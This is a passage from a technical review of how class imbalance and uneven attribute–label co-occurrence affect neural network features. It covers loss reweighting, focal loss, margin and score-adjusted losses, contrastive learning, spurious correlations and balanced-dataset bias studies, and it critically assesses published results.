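In all these experiments, the rare classes had both a small share of the data and few examples. Dong and Zhong argue that the number of examples matters more than the share for how much rare classes benefit from extra weight in the loss. Among 19 rare cell types, those with fewer training cells tended to gain more, with a correlation of −0.77 between the gain and the logarithm of the number of cells. The correlation weakened to −0.53 when they included four types on which every loss failed.

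Within one dataset, however, the number of cells is proportional to the share, so only comparisons between datasets can separate their effects. The best loss Dong and Zhong tested improved performance by about 3% on a dataset with an imbalance ratio of 2,822 and by about 10% on the multiple sclerosis data, which had a ratio of 603. This counts against the imbalance ratio as the explanation, but the evidence is limited because they used only three datasets, which also differ in tissue and difficulty.

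*Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) reports experiments that added minority examples, majority examples, or both to the training data of two neural network classifiers. Adding only minority examples raised test accuracy by about 6%. Adding only majority examples, which reduces the minority's share but not its number, brought little or no gain and sometimes reduced accuracy. Adding both, with five majority examples for each minority one, was less than 2% better than adding the minority examples alone.

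The number of rare examples appears to be the main limit at moderate ratios, and their share of the training data seems to become important when imbalance is severe. In the layer-peeled study, adding examples only to the majority classes lowered minority accuracy. Discarding majority images helped in Buda and colleagues' experiments, but only in some of the more extreme cases.

These experiments measured the accuracy of complete networks, so the harm could come entirely from the last layer. To test the features, researchers could train several networks on the same 50 truck images and increasing numbers of images from the other classes. They could then freeze the features and train a new last layer for each network on a large balanced set of images that none of the networks had seen. More images of cars and ships should normally improve the features a network uses for trucks. If the new last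 layers recognised trucks less accurately as images from other classes were added, the likely cause would be the trucks' shrinking share of the training data.

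## What rebalancing the training does to the features

Rebalancing makes rare classes count for more in training without adding new images. For example, it can give 50 truck images the influence of 5,000. This may improve the features, or it may only make the network more likely to predict "truck".

### The methods and their formulas

Resampling changes how often each class appears in training. Ordinary training draws class k with probability p_k, its label proportion, while balanced sampling draws each of the K classes with probability 1/K. Oversampling does this by repeating images from rare classes, and undersampling by discarding images from common ones.

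Loss weighting leaves the sampling alone and multiplies each example's loss by a weight for its class:

loss = −ω_y log q_y

Here q_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct class y. Many practitioners make ω_y proportional to 1/n_y, where n_y is the number of training examples in class y. Averaged over many batches, this produces the same gradient as balanced sampling, up to a constant factor, but individual batches differ. In a batch of 128 at a ratio of 60 to 1, weighting multiplies the noisy gradient from about two minority images by 60, while balanced sampling draws about 64 minority images.

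Class-balanced weighting is a milder version that replaces 1/n, where n is the number of examples in the class, with (1 − β)/(1 − βⁿ), which levels off for large classes. With 1,000 positive X-rays and 99,000 negative ones, weights of 1/n count each positive 99 times as heavily as each negative, and class-balanced weights with β = 0.9999 count it about 10.5 times as heavily.

Focal loss weights examples by difficulty:

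loss = −(1 − q_y)^γ log q_y

In focal loss with γ = 2, an example keeps 1% of its loss if the network gives the correct class 90% probability, and 25% if it gives it 50%. Rare classes benefit only to the extent that they are harder to classify. For yes-or-no labels, researchers often add a fixed weight of α for positives and 1 − α for negatives.

Other methods adjust the scores before computing the loss. Behnia, Kini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Implicit Geometry of Cross-Entropy Parameterizations for Label-Imbalanced Data*, describe a general form:

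adjusted score_c = δ_c (w_c · h) + ι_c

The network trains on the adjusted scores but predicts with the plain scores, w_c · h, where h is the vector of last-layer features. Setting every δ_c to 1 and ι_c to log p_c gives the training version of the correction by Menon and colleagues. LDAM instead subtracts a margin from only the correct class's score. The margin is proportional to n_y^(−1/4), so it is about 3.2 times as large for a class of 50 images as for a class of 5,000.

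### Moving the boundary or changing the features

Corrections after training, such as subtracting log p_c from each score or rescaling the classifier vectors, can only move the decision boundary. The methods above are applied during training, and their gradients pass through the last layer into the earlier ones, so they can all change the features.

Rebalancing would not require an ideal network to change its features. In the pneumonia example with 1% positives, weighting positives 99 times as heavily raises every image's log-odds by log 99, or about 4.6, which cancels the effect of the label proportion. Adding an offset of −4.6 to the score during training has the same result, because the network's own bias no longer has to supply it.

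Real networks also have to learn their features, and rebalancing affects this from the first training step. Without it, every probability starts at 50%, so each image pushes the score up or down with a strength of 0.5, and the negatives' total push is 99 times the positives'. Weighting makes each positive's push 99 times as strong, so the totals become equal. The offset also makes them equal, because it starts the adjusted probability at 1%, and each positive then pushes with a strength of 0.99 and each negative with 0.01. Both methods therefore give the rare positive images much more influence over the first features.

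Giving rare classes more influence does not guarantee better features. Kang and colleagues found that features learned with ordinary sampling worked better with a new last layer than features learned with balanced sampling. Strong weights can also lower accuracy. In *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) report results on versions of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Weights of 1/n raised accuracy from 45.5% to 47.7% at an imbalance ratio of 50, but lowered it from 36.8% to 25.3% at a ratio of 200. Removing the common classes' advantage should help when all classes count equally in the test, so a loss of over 11 points suggests that the weights made training unstable or led the network to memorise its few rare images.

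### Why loss weights wear off

Loss weights can stop affecting a network's predictions once the network fits its training data perfectly. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and weight ratios of up to 256 to 1 in favor of either class. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect.

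The differently weighted networks also made similar decisions about individual images, agreeing on 82% of test images on average. Networks that differed only in their random seed agreed on 78%. The 82% is based on majority votes over nine runs, which hide some random disagreement, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

The reason lies in the shape of cross-entropy. Let s be the correct class's lead over the other class. When s is large, the loss is close to e^(−s), and a weight changes it to

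ω e^(−s) = e^(−(s − log ω))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as shortening the lead by log 256, or about 5.5. This reduction matters much less when leads are around 500 than when they are around 5, and without regularisation the leads keep growing. In the limit, a linear classifier converges to the widest-margin boundary, which depends only on the positions of the nearest training examples. Score offsets lose their effect for the same reason, but multiplying a score by δ_c has an effect that grows with the score.

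When Byrd and Lipton discarded some of the training images from one class, the network assigned more test images to the other, and loss weights chosen to compensate did not restore the balance. All these results concern predictions, and networks with similar predictions can have different features.

Later work has qualified the finding, first by showing how slowly the weights' effect fades. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that a linear classifier approaches the widest-margin boundary at a rate of only 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps. Halving the remaining distance can require squaring the number of steps, say from 1,000 to a million. Until then, the weights affect how fast the classifier approaches that boundary, and extra weight on examples near it helps. Byrd and Lipton also saw the effect fade slowly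 in BERT, a language model that researchers usually fine-tune for three or four passes over the data. With the most extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes to settle. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models this early period with free features.

Weights also keep an effect when the model cannot fit every example. Xu and colleagues show that the weights then permanently shift the boundary within the part of the data that no linear boundary can separate. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose weights when researchers retrain only the last layer on more examples than it can fit. Noisy labels alone do not create this situation in a large network. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, the network still fitted them, and the weights had little effect.

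The evidence on regularisation is mixed. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty, which works like weight decay, restored some of the effect of importance weights, presumably because it stops the leads from growing. Dropout, which doesn't limit the leads, restored none. For reasons that remain unclear, importance weights also kept some effect in a residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also found that the effect faded on CIFAR-10, but an L2 penalty did not restore it when the classes were imbalanced.

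Changing the loss function is a more direct remedy. Suppose the loss on a confidently classified example falls as s^(−a) instead of e^(−s). A weight then gives

ω s^(−a) = (s / ω^(1/a))^(−a)

which divides the lead by a fixed factor, and that matters however large the lead becomes. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) tested such a loss on imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of face photographs. Among weighted networks that had fitted all their training data, those with the new loss were significantly more accurate than those with cross-entropy.

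### Similar rankings, different units

In *Analyzing the Effects of Handling Data Imbalance on Learned Features*, Khakzar, Li and colleagues (2022) examined how rebalancing affects a network's internal features. They trained some networks on the NIH chest X-rays to report each of many findings and others to separate healthy from unhealthy images. They compared plain cross-entropy, a loss weighted to balance positives and negatives, focal loss, and focal loss with class-balanced weights.

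The four losses gave nearly equal AUROC, the probability that a network scores a random positive image above a random negative one, but the three adjusted losses produced much higher predicted probabilities of disease. Shifting only the decision boundary would have this effect, since it raises every score and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Khakzar and colleagues tested for changes in the features using X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the disease. They counted the units whose strongest activity overlapped a box and averaged the count over images. They also measured how much of each box was covered by the regions that contributed most to the network's answer. The DenseNet in the table is a shortened version of that network.

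| Network and task | Measure | Plain | Weighted | Focal | Class-balanced focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, many findings | Units | 328 | 441 | 570 | 390 |
| | Box coverage | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| ResNet50, healthy or not | Units | 278 | 386 | 414 | 400 |
| | Box coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| DenseNet, many findings | Units | 141 | 157 | 143 | 163 |
| | Box coverage | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
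| DenseNet, healthy or not | Units | 165 | 169 | 170 | 171 |
| | Box coverage | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The study concludes that handling imbalance "consistently" increases the number of disease-related concepts in the network. The unit counts rose in every case, though by only 2 to 4% for DenseNet on the healthy-or-not task. A second count, which includes every separate active region that overlaps a box, fell in one case: for ResNet50 on the many-findings task, it went from 562 with the plain loss to 546 with class-balanced focal loss.

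The effect on box coverage is even less consistent. Focal loss reduced coverage in three of the four settings, and class-balanced focal loss reduced it in one. On the healthy-or-not task, the ResNet50 trained with focal loss had the most disease-related units but the lowest coverage. The weighted loss increased coverage in every setting, but a larger share of the highlighted area fell outside the boxes.

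The counting method makes the rise in the number of units hard to interpret. Khakzar and colleagues set each unit's threshold so that a fixed share of its activations exceeded it, 4% for ResNet50. Each ResNet50 unit has a 7 by 7 grid of positions, so about two positions per image pass the threshold on average, whichever loss the network was trained with. The count can therefore rise just because a unit's strong activity is spread over more images. Some of that activity will overlap a large box by chance, and the study doesn't compare the results with randomly placed boxes. The results are better evidence that the losses changed the features than that the networks learned more about disease. The study also gives only one value for each combination and no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller differences could be noise.

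### Losses that restore an even geometry

Loss weights and score offsets barely change the lengths of the classifier vectors. Behnia and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with five large classes and five small ones, where each large class had ten times as many examples as each small one. With plain cross-entropy, the squared length of the vectors for the large classes was about 2.8 times that for the small classes. (The paper describes 2.8 as a ratio of lengths, but its formula gives 2.7 for the ratio of squared lengths.) Increasing the weights or offsets reduced this ratio only slightly, whereas multiplying the scores could bring it to 1.

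One of their losses multiplies the correct class's lead by a factor that depends on the example's own label. In the free-feature model without a penalty, the requirement that the correct class lead by at least 1 then becomes

δ_y (w_y − w_c) · h ≥ 1

for every training example and every wrong class c. A substitution shows how to choose the factors. Writing h′ for δ_y h turns the condition into the ordinary one, (w_y − w_c) · h′ ≥ 1. The n_k examples of class k then add (n_k/δ_k²)‖h′_k‖² to the total squared length, which the model minimises. If δ_k is √n_k, this is simply ‖h′_k‖², the class sizes disappear from the problem, and the solution is the even arrangement of neural collapse.

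The common classes get the larger factor, so they can satisfy the condition with a smaller lead, and the rare classes end up with a plain-score lead √R times as large. The angles between feature means are equal, but the means of rare classes are also √R times as long, or 3.2 times at a ratio of 10. For ten classes at that ratio, the minority classifier vectors in the model are 88 degrees apart under plain cross-entropy and 96 degrees under the new loss.

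If the factor grows more slowly than √R, the minority vectors still merge as R goes to infinity, and if it grows faster, the majority vectors merge instead. Attaching the factor to each classifier vector, as in the general formula above, prevents both kinds of merging as long as the factor grows at least as fast as R^(1/6), although the arrangement is not fully even.

Trained networks followed the predicted trends, but they converged slowly, and some with extreme factors never fitted all their training data. Behnia and colleagues also caution that this geometry has no established link to accuracy on new images.

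Wang and colleagues start from the even arrangement and work backwards to the weights. In that arrangement every class has the same average loss, and they prove that a network whose class losses stay unequal cannot reach it. They treat reweighting as an inverse problem, in which the desired losses are known and the weights are not. If L_c is the average loss of class c and L̄ is the mean over classes, each weight minimises

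(ω_c L_c − L̄)² + α(ω_c − 1)²

where α keeps the weight close to 1. The solution is

ω_c = (L̄L_c + α) / (L_c² + α)

This rule equalises the weighted losses but not the losses themselves. With α at zero, a class with twice the average loss gets a weight of one half, although a larger weight would help reduce its loss. A separate factor raises the weight of classes that appear in few batches. Equal losses would not guarantee an even arrangement, because the losses are also equal in the uneven centred-label geometry.

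The method nevertheless worked better than the theory suggests. On CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 100, it raised accuracy from 41.6% to 47.9%, and the last layer ended closer to the even arrangement than with the other losses tested. The inverse weights alone reached 46.7%. On ImageNet-LT, accuracy on the rarest group of classes was only 8.3%. Kang and colleagues reached 27.0% by retraining the last layer, but the training differed, so the comparison is rough.

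### Training without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabelled data, so the label proportions do not enter the loss directly. Images of rare classes are still rare, however. In contrastive learning, a common form of self-supervision, the network receives two altered versions of the same image, for example with different crops or colours. It learns to give this pair similar features and to give other images different ones:

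loss = −log [e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + Σ e^(s₋/τ))]

Here s₊ is the similarity within the pair, the sum runs over the similarities s₋ with other images, and τ is a setting called the temperature.

Early evidence favoured this approach. *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance* (2021) compared features learned from balanced and imbalanced datasets of the same total size, a control that many such comparisons lack. In every configuration, imbalance reduced accuracy less for self-supervised features than for supervised ones, both on the original kind of data and on other datasets. But with enough data, supervised features were more accurate on the original kind of data, while self-supervised features were more accurate on other datasets.

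One plausible reason is that a supervised network can discard anything that doesn't help separate the labels. A contrastive network is trained to tell individual images apart, so it may learn details from common classes that also help with rare ones.

Contrastive learning has a frequency bias of its own, however. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, studied a simplified transformer whose inputs are noisy mixtures of features. What varies here is the prevalence of each feature, since the data have no labels. Early in training, a neuron's weight in the direction of feature j grows at each step by a factor of at least about

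1 + η(cε_j − λ)

where ε_j is proportional to the feature's prevalence, η is the step size, λ is the weight decay and c is a constant. As in the two-layer linear network, rare features grow more slowly, and weight decay can outweigh the growth.

Rare features also tend to end up weaker. Liao and colleagues prove upper and lower limits on a feature's final strength. Both limits are proportional to the feature's prevalence, but they are far apart, so a rare feature need not be weaker in every neuron. They also prove a minimum for the number of neurons that specialise in a single feature. Ignoring constant factors, the minimum with ten features is about a tenth of the neurons if all features are equally common, and about one in 10,000 if the rarest is half as common as the most common.

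Their remedy temporarily switches off the neurons with the smallest weights while computing the loss. These neurons tend to encode rare features, so examples with those features get a higher loss and a larger gradient. With linear probes on CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 100, this raised accuracy from 47.1% to 54.9% and narrowed the gap between the most common and rarest fifths of the classes from 7.1 to 4.4 points. On CIFAR-10 at the same ratio, accuracy rose from 74.2% to 81.3%, but the gap stayed at about 5.6 points, so the benefit there was not specific to rare classes.

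The same CIFAR-10 results suggest that something besides imbalance also lowered accuracy. Without the remedy, accuracy was 90.9% on balanced data, almost 17 points higher than at a ratio of 100, but the gap between common and rare classes was only about 4 points smaller. Common classes must therefore have lost accuracy too. If the researchers created the imbalance by removing images, as is usual with this dataset, much of the loss may come from having less data.

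Contrastive learning can also produce minority collapse. In *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues (2026) treat the features as free variables with a maximum length of 1 and consider one majority class and several equally small minority classes. For a standard contrastive loss with a temperature of 1, they prove that if the majority makes up at least 92.92% of the data, the minority classes merge into a single point directly opposite the majority. The threshold is 94.38% if the comparison images come only from other classes.

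These thresholds are sufficient but not necessary. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 2,700 images of one CIFAR-10 class and 150 of each of two others, so that the largest class made up 90% of the data, the two small classes merged almost completely. With 1,500, 750 and 750 images, the small classes were about 93 or 102 degrees apart, depending on which images were used for comparison. Three balanced classes would be 120 degrees apart.

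The 92.92% result probably does not cover training without labels, although Nguyen and colleagues present it as doing so. Their proof treats the collapse of each class to a point as the best solution, but a network that only has to match altered versions of the same image can do better. If every image's features pointed at right angles to all the others, each comparison image would add e^(−1), or about 0.37, to the sum in the loss, measured relative to the matching pair. When three balanced classes have each collapsed to a point, the average is 0.48, because a third of the comparison images share the features of the image being matched. Keeping images apart therefore gives a lower loss, provided the features have enough dimensions. In the experiments, even the setting described as unsupervised used class labels to choose the matching images. The result is good evidence of minority collapse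 in contrastive learning with labels, but whether it happens without them remains open.

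## When an attribute and a label occur together unevenly

Rebalancing can give every label equal weight and still leave a dataset lopsided in another way. Suppose a hospital collects 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 500 show pneumonia and 500 came from portable machines. Both of these datasets fit that description:

| | A: portable | A: fixed | B: portable | B: fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 250 | 250 | 450 | 50 |
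| No pneumonia | 250 | 250 | 50 | 450 |

The label proportion and the prevalence of portable machines are 50% in both datasets, and only the joint proportions differ. In dataset A, knowing the machine type does not help predict the diagnosis. In dataset B, a classifier that recognised only the machine type would be right 90% of the time, and its average loss could fall to 0.33, compared with 0.69 for a classifier that always predicted 50%. Weighting the labels would change nothing, because they are already equally common.

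Identifying the machine can help a network a lot in dataset B while it is still learning to recognise pneumonia, but in either dataset it would not help a network that already did so perfectly. Because the network's only output is the diagnosis, it can encode the machine strongly, weakly or not at all, unlike a network with a separate output for each attribute.

### What training strengthens and weakens

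Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, directly controlled how often attributes and labels occurred together. They generated images of single objects, each with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify the images by one of these attributes. They used linear probes to decode all three attributes from the upper layers, and compared the results with those from untrained networks.

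When the attributes were independent, training made the target attribute easier to read, unless the probe could already read it perfectly. The other two attributes, which had no relation to the label, generally became harder to read, though the probes still did better than chance. AlexNet's fully connected layers had only 29 units in this experiment, which may have forced out some irrelevant information, but ResNet-50 showed the same pattern.

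Hermann and Lampinen next made two attributes match perfectly (all triangles were red, for example), so either one was enough to predict the label. The networks encoded one attribute much better than the other, with colour ahead of shape and shape ahead of texture. This ranking matched how easily the probes could read each attribute before training. The weaker attribute was sometimes harder to read than in an untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

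In a third experiment, one attribute always predicted the label, and a second matched the label in 10% to 90% of images, where 10% meant no correlation because there were ten values. Over most of this range, the second attribute was about as readable as in an untrained network, or less so, and it became slightly more readable only at 90%. Hermann and Lampinen had expected it to become steadily easier to read as the correlation rose. The result is close to ideal, since the second attribute adds no information about the label beyond what the first provides.

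Networks depart further from the ideal when the better predictor is harder to compute. Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones that contained two attributes, an easy one that a single linear layer could extract and a hard one that required a parity calculation. The hard attribute matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy attribute matched it 80% of the time, the networks still relied mainly on the easy one. If the two attributes err independently, always following the hard one is the most accurate rule, so this preference lowers accuracy.

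Although the training set had only 256 examples, the same networks learned the hard attribute when the easy one didn't predict the label. This suggests that the easy attribute had kept the networks from learning the hard one, rather than that the hard one was too difficult to learn. Probes could reliably read the hard attribute only from networks that used it, but they could read the easy one fairly well even when it didn't predict the label.

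### Why an early attribute slows a later one

A short calculation shows how crowding out can work. Let the label y, the easy attribute e and the intended attribute c each be +1 or −1, equally often. Suppose c always equals y, and e equals y with probability p. At the start, the signal that strengthens c is proportional to the average of c × y, which is 1. Once the network has fitted e, its expected label is (2p − 1)e, and only the remaining error drives further learning:

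average of c × (y − (2p − 1)e) = 1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p)

The signal for c falls to 64% of its original strength when p is 0.8, to 36% when p is 0.9 and to 4% when p is 0.99. At p = 1, it disappears as the network becomes confident. Half of the remaining signal comes from the examples in which e and c disagree, however rare they are, so a few dozen such examples can strongly influence what the network learns.

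The optimiser also affects how well the network encodes the weaker attribute. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is slightly higher than at the current weights. By their analysis, SAM spreads influence more evenly over the training examples and slows the learning of attributes that the network already encodes well. On the CelebA face photographs, probes trained on balanced data misread hair colour in 10.9% of cases and gender in 20.9% after SGD, compared with 8.7% and 15.1% after SAM. Probe errors on the harder attribute also fell on three other datasets, but on one of them the difference was within the variation between runs.

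### Predicting which attribute wins

If every attribute had a fixed strength, researchers could predict which of two redundant attributes a classifier would follow. For a linear classifier on frozen activations, simple geometry supplies such a number. Suppose attribute A shifts the activations by a vector d_A and attribute B shifts them by d_B. In the training data, one class has both attributes and the other has neither, so the class means differ by d_A + d_B. A basic linear classifier scores a new input by its position along this direction, measured from the midpoint between the means. An input with A but not B lies at ½(d_A − d_B) from the midpoint, and its score is

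½(d_A − d_B) · (d_A + d_B) = ½(‖d_A‖² − ‖d_B‖²)

The classifier follows the attribute with the longer shift. An attribute's strength is the squared length of its shift, and the difference between two attributes' strengths predicts the margin.

Informal experiments with a small language model support the idea. They paired 37 attributes of short passages, such as whether the text was in Spanish or contained computer code, so that both attributes in a pair predicted the label perfectly. A single strength for each attribute correctly predicted which one the classifier would rely on in about 96% of held-out pairs when the classifier was a linear probe, and in 92% when training updated the whole model. The lengths of the shifts explained these strengths well for the probes but less well for the fully trained models, perhaps because full training can change the shifts themselves. Adding passages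 in which the two attributes disagreed moved the classifier towards the intended attribute, and the number of these passages mattered more than their share of the data.

### How much of the intended attribute survives

Correlations in real datasets are rarely perfect. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) studies six datasets in which the label tends to occur with another attribute. One of them, Waterbirds, was made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The background alone identifies the type of bird in 95% of the training images.

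In CelebA, where the label is blond hair, gender is a weaker clue. Only 24% of the women are blond, so a classifier given only a person's gender would be most accurate if it always predicted "not blond". But the odds of blond hair are about 15 times as high for women as for men, so using gender still reduces the loss.

Izmailov and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way, froze everything below the last layer, and fitted a new last layer on separate data. Where possible, this data had equal numbers of every combination of label and attribute. For Waterbirds, that meant at most 133 images of each. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, which is usually a rare combination such as blond men. The networks in the last column were trained with group DRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss.

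| Dataset | Label | Other attribute | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, new last layer | Group DRO, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 68.9% | 91.1% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | 44.0% | 89.4% | 91.1% |
| Satellite images | Land use | Region | 31.4% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| Chest X-rays* | Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 68.8 | 71.6 | – |
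| Sentence pairs | Logical relation | Negation words | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.3% |
| Online comments | Toxicity | Mention of a demographic group | 61.0% | 78.8% | 77.3% |

*AUROC × 100, for the worse of two groups.

The ordinary CelebA network misclassified more than half of the worst group, but its features contained enough information to classify almost 90% of that group correctly. When both were given new last layers, networks trained with group DRO were at most about 2 points better than ordinary ones, so most of that method's advantage comes from its last layer. Kang and colleagues found a similar result for rare labels.

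The smaller gains are harder to interpret. The X-ray data had no healthy patients with chest drains, so the researchers couldn't balance the combinations. In the satellite data, the images used to train the new last layer came from the same later years as the test images, so adapting to newer images may explain some of the gain.

The image networks had already learned much of the information about birds from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With a new last layer, a ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% on the worst group, and 92.9% after training on it. A larger network went from 94.0% to 94.3%. Waterbirds therefore shows that training on skewed joint proportions doesn't destroy the information about birds, but it is poor evidence that networks learn this information from such data. The other image datasets are better evidence, since training on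 them improved the result for every network tested.

Izmailov and colleagues also trained new last layers to predict the other attribute. In many of the CelebA networks, gender became harder to predict during training, even though it helps to predict hair colour. There was no consistent change for the background in Waterbirds or the region in the satellite images. After training on the sentence pairs, a language model encoded both the logical relation and the negation words more clearly. Training therefore does not always strengthen a network's representation of an attribute that correlates with the label, perhaps because these networks started with far more information about some attributes than the task required.

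### Does balancing remove the attribute?

Balancing the joint proportions makes an attribute on its own useless for predicting the label. The attribute remains in the inputs, though, and the experiments with coloured shapes suggest that the network will still encode it to some degree.

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested this with networks that recognise objects in the COCO photo collection and actions in the imSitu collection. They discarded images until each object or action occurred about equally often with men and with women. They then trained one classifier to predict a person's gender from the network's output scores and another to predict it from the correct labels. They tested both on equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right half the time.

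| Photographs | Training data | Gender guessed from the labels | Gender guessed from the network's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Original | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| COCO | Balanced | 53.2% | 63.2% |
| imSitu | Original | 68.3% | 76.9% |
| imSitu | Balanced | 54.0% | 74.8% |

Balancing removed most of the information about gender from the labels, but much less of it from the networks' scores. The scores depend only on the last-layer features, so those features must contain at least as much information about gender as the scores do.

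Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled attributes are responsible. If children often appear in cooking scenes, a network may learn to associate children with cooking, and if children also appear more often with women, the network's cooking score will carry information about gender. Researchers can't balance a dataset for attributes that nobody has labelled. Consistent with this explanation, the classifier still guessed gender correctly in 64% of cases with everyone in the COCO images blacked out.

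Their stronger conclusion, that balancing the data does not change how much gender bias is amplified, depends on an uneven comparison. They define amplification as how much more accurately gender can be guessed from the network's scores than from labels with about as many errors as the network makes. But the labels are only yes or no, while the scores are continuous and can carry more information about the image. Some of the measured amplification could therefore appear in any network.

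Training directly against the attribute had a larger effect. Wang and colleagues added a second network that predicted gender from an internal layer, and penalised the main network when the prediction was correct. On the original imSitu data, this cut the accuracy of predicting gender from 76.9% to 62.7%. Combining it with balancing lowered the accuracy to 57.5%.

### Balanced answers from unbalanced features

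The difference between what a network encodes and what it uses is clearer in text classifiers. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained the language model RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from short biographies. They balanced the genders within each occupation in two versions of the training data, repeating biographies in one (oversampling) and discarding them in the other (subsampling). In a third version, they deleted first names and gendered words.

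A score called compression measured how easily a probe could learn gender from the representation. The probe learns from each batch of gender labels before predicting the next, and the score is how much its predictions shorten the message needed to transmit the labels. The biographies used for probing had equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, so the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising occupations.

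Orgad and colleagues measured bias in the classifier's predictions by calculating the difference in recall between women and men for each occupation and correlating it with the share of women in that occupation. They then froze the features, retrained the last layer on the original data, and measured the bias again.

| Version of the model | Compression | Bias | Bias after retraining the last layer |
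|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the task | 10.1 | – | – |
| Original data | 4.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampling | 8.5 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampling | 3.6 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Gendered words deleted | 1.7 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling more than halved the bias in the answers but did not significantly change how easily the probe could extract gender. Most of the bias returned after a new last layer was trained. Another measure compares the true occupations of men and women who receive the same prediction. On that measure, the subsampled model stayed much less biased even after retraining, at 1.3 compared with 9.7 for the model trained on the original data. The paper's description of the improvement as mainly cosmetic therefore fits some measures of bias better than others.

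Oversampling doubled compression relative to training on the original data. Compression was still lower than before the model learned the task, so repeating biographies may have preserved information about gender that ordinary training discards, rather than teaching the model more about it.

Orgad and colleagues also kept RoBERTa's weights fixed and trained only a final layer on the subsampled data. The correlation used to measure bias was just 0.15. Balanced data can therefore produce much less biased answers without changing the representation.

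### When the balance between groups matters

The studies above balance an attribute within each label. Groups can also have the same mix of labels but make up different shares of the training data. *Representation Invariance and Allocation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) proposes that these shares matter only when the network represents the groups differently. If the network produces similar activations for older and younger patients with the same diagnosis, a last layer trained on one group should work on the other.

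They measure the difference with the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose this distance, averaged over the labels, is at most ε. They compare two last layers trained on different mixes of the groups, with the same label proportion overall and within each group, and prove that

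change in a group's accuracy ≤ 4ε + change in overall accuracy

The proof works because a classifier whose only input is the activations can't treat two groups very differently if their activations are nearly the same. When both groups have the same label proportions, each group's accuracy is within ε of the overall accuracy for any last layer. Comparing two last layers then gives a tighter limit, with 2ε in place of 4ε.

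Even the tighter limit is often loose. In a network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even, the measured distance between digits below five and the rest was 0.17, which would allow a change of 34 points, so the experiments are more informative than the theorem. Alloula and colleagues varied each group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% with the total size fixed. Accuracy on the lower or higher digits dropped sharply when that group's share became small, but the mix of red and green digits made almost no difference. The measured distance between the two colours was about half that between the lower and higher digits, and close to the distance between random groups.

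The same relationship held in chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. For X-rays, the type of machine and the angle of the image mattered more than the patient's gender or race. Neither a group's share of the original training data nor the network's initial accuracy on that group predicted how much the group would benefit from a larger share.

The theorem requires label proportions to stay constant, but the experiments on real data let them vary. Fluid around the lungs, which the network had to detect, appeared in 35% of X-rays from portable machines and 11% of those from fixed machines. Changing the mix of machines therefore also changed the label proportion, which can raise the loss on one group just by shifting the network's bias.

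AUROC helps separate the two effects because it ignores such shifts. When Alloula and colleagues retrained only the last layer, a larger share of comments that mention race reduced the loss on those comments, but the average effect on AUROC was zero. When they trained the whole network, increasing a group's share of the comments from 0 to 100% raised AUROC by about 0.04. The mix of groups can therefore affect more than the bias, but probably by less than the changes in loss suggest.

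Changing the mix barely affected how far apart the groups were in the representation, even when the whole network was free to change. Alloula and colleagues suggest that some of this separation is necessary for the task, since a disease can look different from the front and from the side. They also trained a network with a penalty on the separation between the two views. Its accuracy became less sensitive to the mix of views, but overall accuracy fell by more than 10 points, so the sensitivity may have dropped partly because the network learned less about the disease.

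## Word and fact frequency in language models

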